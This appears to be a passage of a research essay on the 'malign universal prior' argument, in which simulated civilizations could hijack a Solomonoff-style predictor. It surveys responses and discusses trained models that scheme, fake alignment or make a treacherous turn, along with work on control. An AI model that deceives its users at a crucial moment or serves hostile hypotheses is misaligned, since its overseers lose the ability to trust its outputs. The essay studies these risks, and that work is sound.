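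This supplies part of what Wyeth found missing, and the paper thanks him for discussions. But its discussion and list of limitations don't mention malign hypotheses, and the theory doesn't appear to remove their advantage. A hypothesis is still a program that produces one agent's history of actions and observations, so it has to pick that agent out from everything else in its universe. A simulated copy would also have the same history and choose its actions in the same way, so seeing itself as part of a universe doesn't help the agent tell which universe it is in.

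The oracle may even make an attack easier. In nostalgebraist's objection, the inhabitants of a hypothesis can't calculate what a more powerful predictor will do, but here the hypotheses include universes whose inhabitants can consult the same oracle as the agent. Meulemans and colleagues don't consider this possibility, and they call the shared oracle an important limitation that future work should try to remove.

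One of their results is also relevant to threats. An agent can have what they call a dogmatic belief, for example that any departure from its present behavior would lead to disaster. It never departs from that behavior, so it never learns that the belief is false. They show that, for some reference machines, such beliefs can keep agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead from finding the best behavior, even when the agents' hypotheses include the true universe. The problem can be worse for agents that think of themselves as part of the universe, because they may treat their own departure as evidence that they live in a bad universe.

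Wyeth had noticed the same difference between threats and promises in his discussion of simulators. An agent that does what the simulators want soon finds out whether they give it the promised reward, but an agent that always obeys to avoid punishment never learns whether the threat was real.

### What would settle the disputes

The table lists the steps that remain in dispute and the kind of result that would count for or against each.

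| Disputed step | Result that would support it | Result that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A civilization can control something easier to read than a camera | A toy universe in which this is provably true of typical cameras | A plausible rule for reading a camera that is simpler than every rule for reading something a civilization controls |
| Simulated life is the shortest way to pick out important data | A proof that any other definition of importance takes more bits | A shorter program that picks out the same data without agents |
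| The inhabitants can predict people who use a stronger predictor | A formal model in which they get a chosen message through | A proof that only random noise gets through |
| Enough civilizations attack, and their efforts don't cancel out | A model in which civilizations that can't communicate still agree on what to send | A proof that nearly all of them would choose to leave the prior alone |
| The prior gives simulations more weight than it should | An inductor that knows it is part of the world and gives them much less weight on the same data | An inductor of that kind that gives them just as much |

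Christiano himself proposed the test for reading a camera when he challenged Cohen to describe a rule for which Christiano couldn't find a simpler one that favored the civilization. Sceptics could most easily make progress on the definition of importance, because they would need only a single short program. Proving the argument's side is harder because it requires showing that no shorter program exists, which mathematicians can rarely do for a particular string.

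We can sometimes show by counting that a typical camera takes many bits to pick out. Fewer than 2^100 programs are shorter than 100 bits, so if a universe contains 2^150 possible cameras, almost all of them take at least 100 bits to pick out. But the cameras that people use for important decisions aren't typical, and a good definition of importance might pick them out in far fewer bits.

On the question in the last row, Taylor's 2017 counterexample suggests that predicting the aliens' message might still be reasonable for an inductor that models itself as part of the world, if the aliens have built enough copies of the inductor. Even then, people who acted on the prediction could lose control of their future.

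## Do researchers now treat the problem as central, solved or a curiosity?

There doesn't seem to be a survey of what alignment researchers think about the malign prior argument, so the evidence is limited to what individuals write and choose to work on. LessWrong's page on the topic, which abramdemski last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts dated from June 2018 to April 2025. It omits some important work, including Christiano's original post and Kosoy's theory, and the problem may matter to researchers who never post about it. Still, ten posts in almost seven years suggests that a small group returns to the subject occasionally.

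### People who need to write down a prior

The argument matters most to researchers whose designs require an explicit prior. One of them sketched a goal for a very powerful chatbot, which would say whatever an earlier version of its user would want it to say after reflecting for a very long time, much like Christiano's 2012 proposal. The chatbot has to infer this from the conversation so far, so it needs a prior over what its user might be like. The researcher called malignancy in the prior "a strong crux of the goal-design part of alignment".

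This prior doesn't have to contain an exact model of the user, as long as some of its hypotheses would hand control back to the real person and the conversation singles these out before hostile hypotheses can do any harm. A hostile hypothesis might, for example, lead the chatbot to print text that manipulates its user or exploits a hardware fault.

The author suggested describing the user's beliefs directly instead of using programs as hypotheses. For every statement, the prior would specify how likely the user is to give it any particular probability. A few rules would be fixed, such as the user's certainty about plain truths. The rest would be tendencies for beliefs to start out uncertain, change slowly and move toward logical consistency. Designers would also estimate how many bits of information the user's beliefs contain and how many bits they change by each second. Users could add claims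 about themselves, for instance that they would repeat a text word for word if asked.

The difficulty is making the beliefs consistent enough to be useful. The author considered adding rules of inference and favoring simpler sets of rules, but wondered whether this was just the universal prior "with extra steps". If so, the approach would face the same hostile hypotheses. The author called the mathematics mostly "pseudomath" and hoped someone else would develop it.

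In other work on the foundations of agency, the argument is part of the background. *Legitimate Deliberation*, a post from November 2025, proposes that AI systems should aim for legitimate reasoning, which is reasoning that people ought to trust. It mentions malign priors once, to explain why Solomonoff induction can't fully define good reasoning. Somebody still has to choose a reference machine, and the choice can be important. The post's many marks of legitimacy include a prior close to people's own, or to one they would justifiably endorse, which is similar to what Christiano wanted from plan A.

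A commenter on that post extended the worry from priors to logic. An AI that reasons about hostile agents may work out what persuasive arguments they would make, and then be influenced by those arguments. The commenter proposed letting one part of the AI explore such ideas while keeping them away from the other parts.

### Conditional solutions

None of these researchers claims to have solved the problem for a system that people could build. The closest results are inside formal theories, such as Cohen's theorem about a cautious imitator and Kosoy's removal of the bridge rule, and both need assumptions that no real system yet meets or calculations that none can yet perform. In *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, Kosoy also mentions a more direct remedy, an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses. Designers might be able to construct one if they knew enough about which civilizations simple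 universes produce, but she warns that this could be very difficult in practice.

Another possible solution is to collect more data. The error bound limits the universal predictor's total error, so people could wait until it had no serious mistakes left to make before asking it anything important. The writer who set out this argument immediately noted two problems. Nobody can calculate how much data is enough. The guarantee also applies only to worlds that a computer could simulate, which excludes a world where people act on the outputs of an uncomputable predictor, as they would want to do.

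A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suspected that the problem belonged to decision theory. Simulators gain nothing by targeting an agent that would never do what they want, so an agent could protect itself by refusing in advance. Another participant replied that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply any policy, and that hostile hypotheses wouldn't look like attackers to the agent. It might only notice that its model of the world has begun to predict disaster for most of the actions it could take. This reply is especially strong for a pure predictor, which has nothing to refuse because it only reports its beliefs and other people act on them.

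Bengio's Scientist AI project makes the most direct case that a practical design would escape the attack. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites Christiano's 2016 post and gives two reasons to doubt that the posterior would favor hypotheses with hidden goals. In this design, a hypothesis is a set of variables, each with a few direct causes. Adding an agent to a hypothesis takes extra bits, and even 10 extra bits would reduce its prior probability by a factor of 1,024. The agent would probably also make the hypothesis less accurate at predicting real data, which would lower its posterior probability further. The paper calls for further research on the threat.

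Neither reason works against the attack as Christiano described it, because his agents come from a separate, simple program, not from additions to an honest theory. They also predict accurately until the decision they care about. The case against the attack is stronger if designers restrict hypotheses to short lists of causes. There may be no compact way to describe the evolution of a whole civilization in that form, in which case an agent would need the extra bits. Designers would still have to show that a system restricted this way could predict well enough to be useful.

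A more recent paper on the same project, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), claims that training a system to approximate the posterior, using data rewritten as Bengio described in his talk, gives it an incentive to be accurate and honest. But the posterior is still only as trustworthy as the prior.

### The case for a curiosity

In 2022, Charlie Steiner started with the intuition that the universal prior wasn't particularly malign. After making some rough estimates, he decided he had been wrong, but he still concluded that the problem was "mostly a curiosity".

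Steiner compared programs that could reproduce one person's observations. A person who lives for 80 years and takes in 10 million bits a second accumulates about 10^16 bits. The Earth has about 10^51 electrons, so a program that listed the state of the Earth would be far longer than the data it had to explain. Like Xu, Steiner thought a program that simulated the whole universe would be shorter. He expected most of its length to go to picking out the observer, because the universe contains an enormous number of similar observers when every quantum branch is counted.

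A hostile civilization only has to pick out its target from among the people who use Solomonoff induction, so its advantage depends on how many of them there are. Every figure in the table is invented, including the 2^1000 similar observers in the universe. The table leaves out the rules for reading data from each universe, which Steiner thought would slightly favor the hostile program.

| Part of the program | Honest (bits) | Hostile, with one user (bits) | Hostile, if every observer is a user (bits) |
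|---|---|---|---|
| The universe it simulates | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Picking out our universe from others | – | 300 | 300 |
| Picking out the observer | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | **1,300** | **600** | **1,600** |

The hostile program is 700 bits shorter and will control the answer if only one person ever uses the predictor, but it is 300 bits longer if everyone uses it, so an ordinary user is probably safe. Steiner made an exception for users who stand out, such as the first person in the universe to find such a machine and make a crucial decision with it. The attack works again there because it takes few bits to pick out that person.

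Steiner also answered the objection that a simulated civilization can't predict people who own a more powerful computer than it does. The civilization can simulate their world up to the first time anyone consults the machine, because nothing before then depends on the machine's output. After that, it could follow every possible output separately, which takes one extra bit for each bit the machine prints. The honest program can't calculate those bits either, so it needs the same number of extra bits.

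None of this worried Steiner much, because nobody has a Solomonoff predictor. Gradient descent on a network of fixed size is unaffected by programs the network can't run. A network might still reason abstractly about what a hostile civilization would do, but he thought this was hard even in theory. Beings in a simple universe needn't have simple desires, as our own universe shows. And the data they would send are usually a string of bits whose long-term effects are unclear to anyone who hasn't run the simulation.

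AI systems can come closer to the universal prior for a very long time before any simulated civilization affects their predictions. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) treats today's language models as approximations of the ideal method, and notes that computable functions can approximate the prior increasingly well. The usual way to do this is to run more programs for longer, and to add each program's weight only once it has printed the data. If a simulated civilization needs 10^60 steps to produce its output, an approximation that stops after 10^30 steps gives it no weight.

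Other sceptics are less definite. Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, isn't sure whether the question is "purely academic" or relevant to alignment. One of his commenters argued that any prior can be exploited if it is wrong by a few orders of magnitude, but didn't expect this to happen to real AI. The commenter expects the first superintelligent systems to reason loosely and use common sense, as people do, and to adopt a formal theory of reasoning only after considering problems like this one far more carefully than humans have. This prediction may be right, but it is speculative because no such systems exist yet.

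### Could it happen on present hardware?

Cleo Nardo also assumed at first that Christiano's argument had little to do with ordinary machine learning. In December 2022, Nardo described how a version of it might apply to a language model even if the model didn't simulate anything.

In Nardo's example, Alice finds a box with a large red button and asks a predictor whether the box makes ice cream. Pressing the button would actually release hostile creatures into her world. Nardo imagines an ideal machine that answers such questions by simulating every possible world and counting those where the answer is yes. Some simulated worlds contain the same kind of creatures, who want Alice to press the button. They could send their own world's copy of Alice a real ice-cream maker, which would raise the count slightly. If the machine had poor security, they could break out of their simulation and set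 its answer to 0.99.

No language model can do this counting, but one might have learned to answer questions by predicting what such a machine would say. If it predicted that the creatures would corrupt the machine, it would give Alice the corrupted answer. The model would only have to follow an argument like Christiano's, which may well be in its training data.

The model would then be answering a substitute question, as the human simulator does in ELK. Nardo's weakest assumption is that training would support the substitute as well as the original. People strongly influence a language model's training, so it is easy to see why a model would learn to predict what they believe, but much harder to see why it would learn to predict an imaginary machine that nobody consults. Nardo offers no experiment in which a model does anything like this.

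The example avoids one of Steiner's objections because the creatures' preferences are obvious. Steiner had conceded a similar exception in reply to a comment. If he built a bomb that would destroy the universe when the predictor printed a 1, people could perhaps expect most simulated civilizations to prefer a 0. In most decisions, the attackers' preferences would be much harder to guess.

Kosoy's view also makes computing power less of an obstacle to the attack. In an exchange about her work, a commenter, apparently Kosoy, said that the predictor uses metacosmology to infer what the attacker would do, rather than literally simulating it. The person replying agreed that this was better than running simulations, but said it still seemed wrong for the predictor to learn about the world by working out what other agents would conclude when it could learn the same lessons directly.

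Another of Steiner's commenters considered an AI clever enough to have a theory of all possible universes. Such an AI might conclude that someone was probably simulating it, but the commenter gave three reasons not to worry. First, there may be no fact that settles how much weight each universe deserves. Second, even a superintelligent AI might be unable to discover what its simulators wanted. Third, the AI could adopt a policy of ignoring threats and never investigating whether it was in a simulation, which would give simulators less reason to bother with it.

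These doubts make an attack on present systems look unlikely, but only the one about limited computing power is specific to present hardware. The other doubts are about how much an AI could infer and how it would respond, and Matolcsi's example of an honest Oracle depends on the same things. Relying on a model not to know these arguments would be a mistake, since they are on public websites.

### Two problems with one name

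Much of the disagreement about relevance comes from treating two problems as one. The first is whether beings in other universes could influence a predictor, and the second is whether training could select a model that predicts well to serve its own goals and later stops predicting well. One participant in the discussion of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* described the malign prior as the idea of "optimization daemons" applied directly to Solomonoff induction, which makes the first problem a special case of the second.

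The phrase "malign prior" has also spread to cases without simulators. One essay applies it to the goals a trained AI might have. Many goals could lead an AI to perform well in training, so the goal it ends up with depends on a prior over goals as well as on its training scores. The essay calls this prior malign if it favors goals that make deception and disaster useful.

Steiner thought that researchers would learn little about one problem by solving the other. Trained networks may come to contain agents because pursuing goals is a good way to get things done. A program in the universal prior contains agents because it simulates a universe for long enough that intelligent life appears, and those agents are dangerous because of the extreme computing power behind them. He is right that the causes differ. Arguments that real computers are too small for the attack therefore don't apply to trained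 networks, which can acquire goals of their own without simulating a universe.

The two problems share the difficulty of the treacherous turn, since past accuracy doesn't prove honesty in either case. Someone could accept this and still reject every claim about distant civilizations.

### What people work on

Most current work in the field is about trained models. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) organizes about 800 links to research agendas and their results. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry.

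One of the largest efforts the reviewers describe is iterative alignment, in which companies repeatedly adjust a model's behavior by training it on its outputs. They estimate that the equivalent of more than 500 people work on it full-time. Their summary of the reasoning behind it includes "assume no mesaoptimisers" and "assume no simulated agents". The wording is the reviewers', not the companies', and "simulated agents" may mean characters that a language model imitates rather than distant civilizations. Still, people who assume that a model contains no learned optimizer with its own goals probably wouldn't spend time on a stranger version of that problem.

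Other teams directly study the risk that a trained model is itself hostile. Arb Research lists OpenAI's work testing whether training can prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Google DeepMind researchers have evaluated models for stealth and for awareness of their own situation. Anthropic researchers have studied why some models pretend to be aligned, and Hubinger, who wrote about deceptive circuits in 2019, leads the company's alignment stress-testing team. Researchers working on a separate approach, called control, assume that an AI is already trying to defeat its safety measures and look for ways to get useful work from it anyway.

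The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), matches research agendas to 13 core problems, and the malign prior isn't one of them. It counts 29 agendas that address goals that generalize badly to new situations, 26 that address a superintelligence fooling its human supervisors, and 24 that address the difficulty of specifying human values. The omission is weak evidence of neglect, because the list is based on one that a single researcher, davidad, wrote in 2023, and the reviewers guessed which problems each agenda would help with. Work on malign priors could also fall under one of the broader problems, since a predictor that deceives its users at a crucial moment has, in a sense, both generalized badly and fooled its supervisors.
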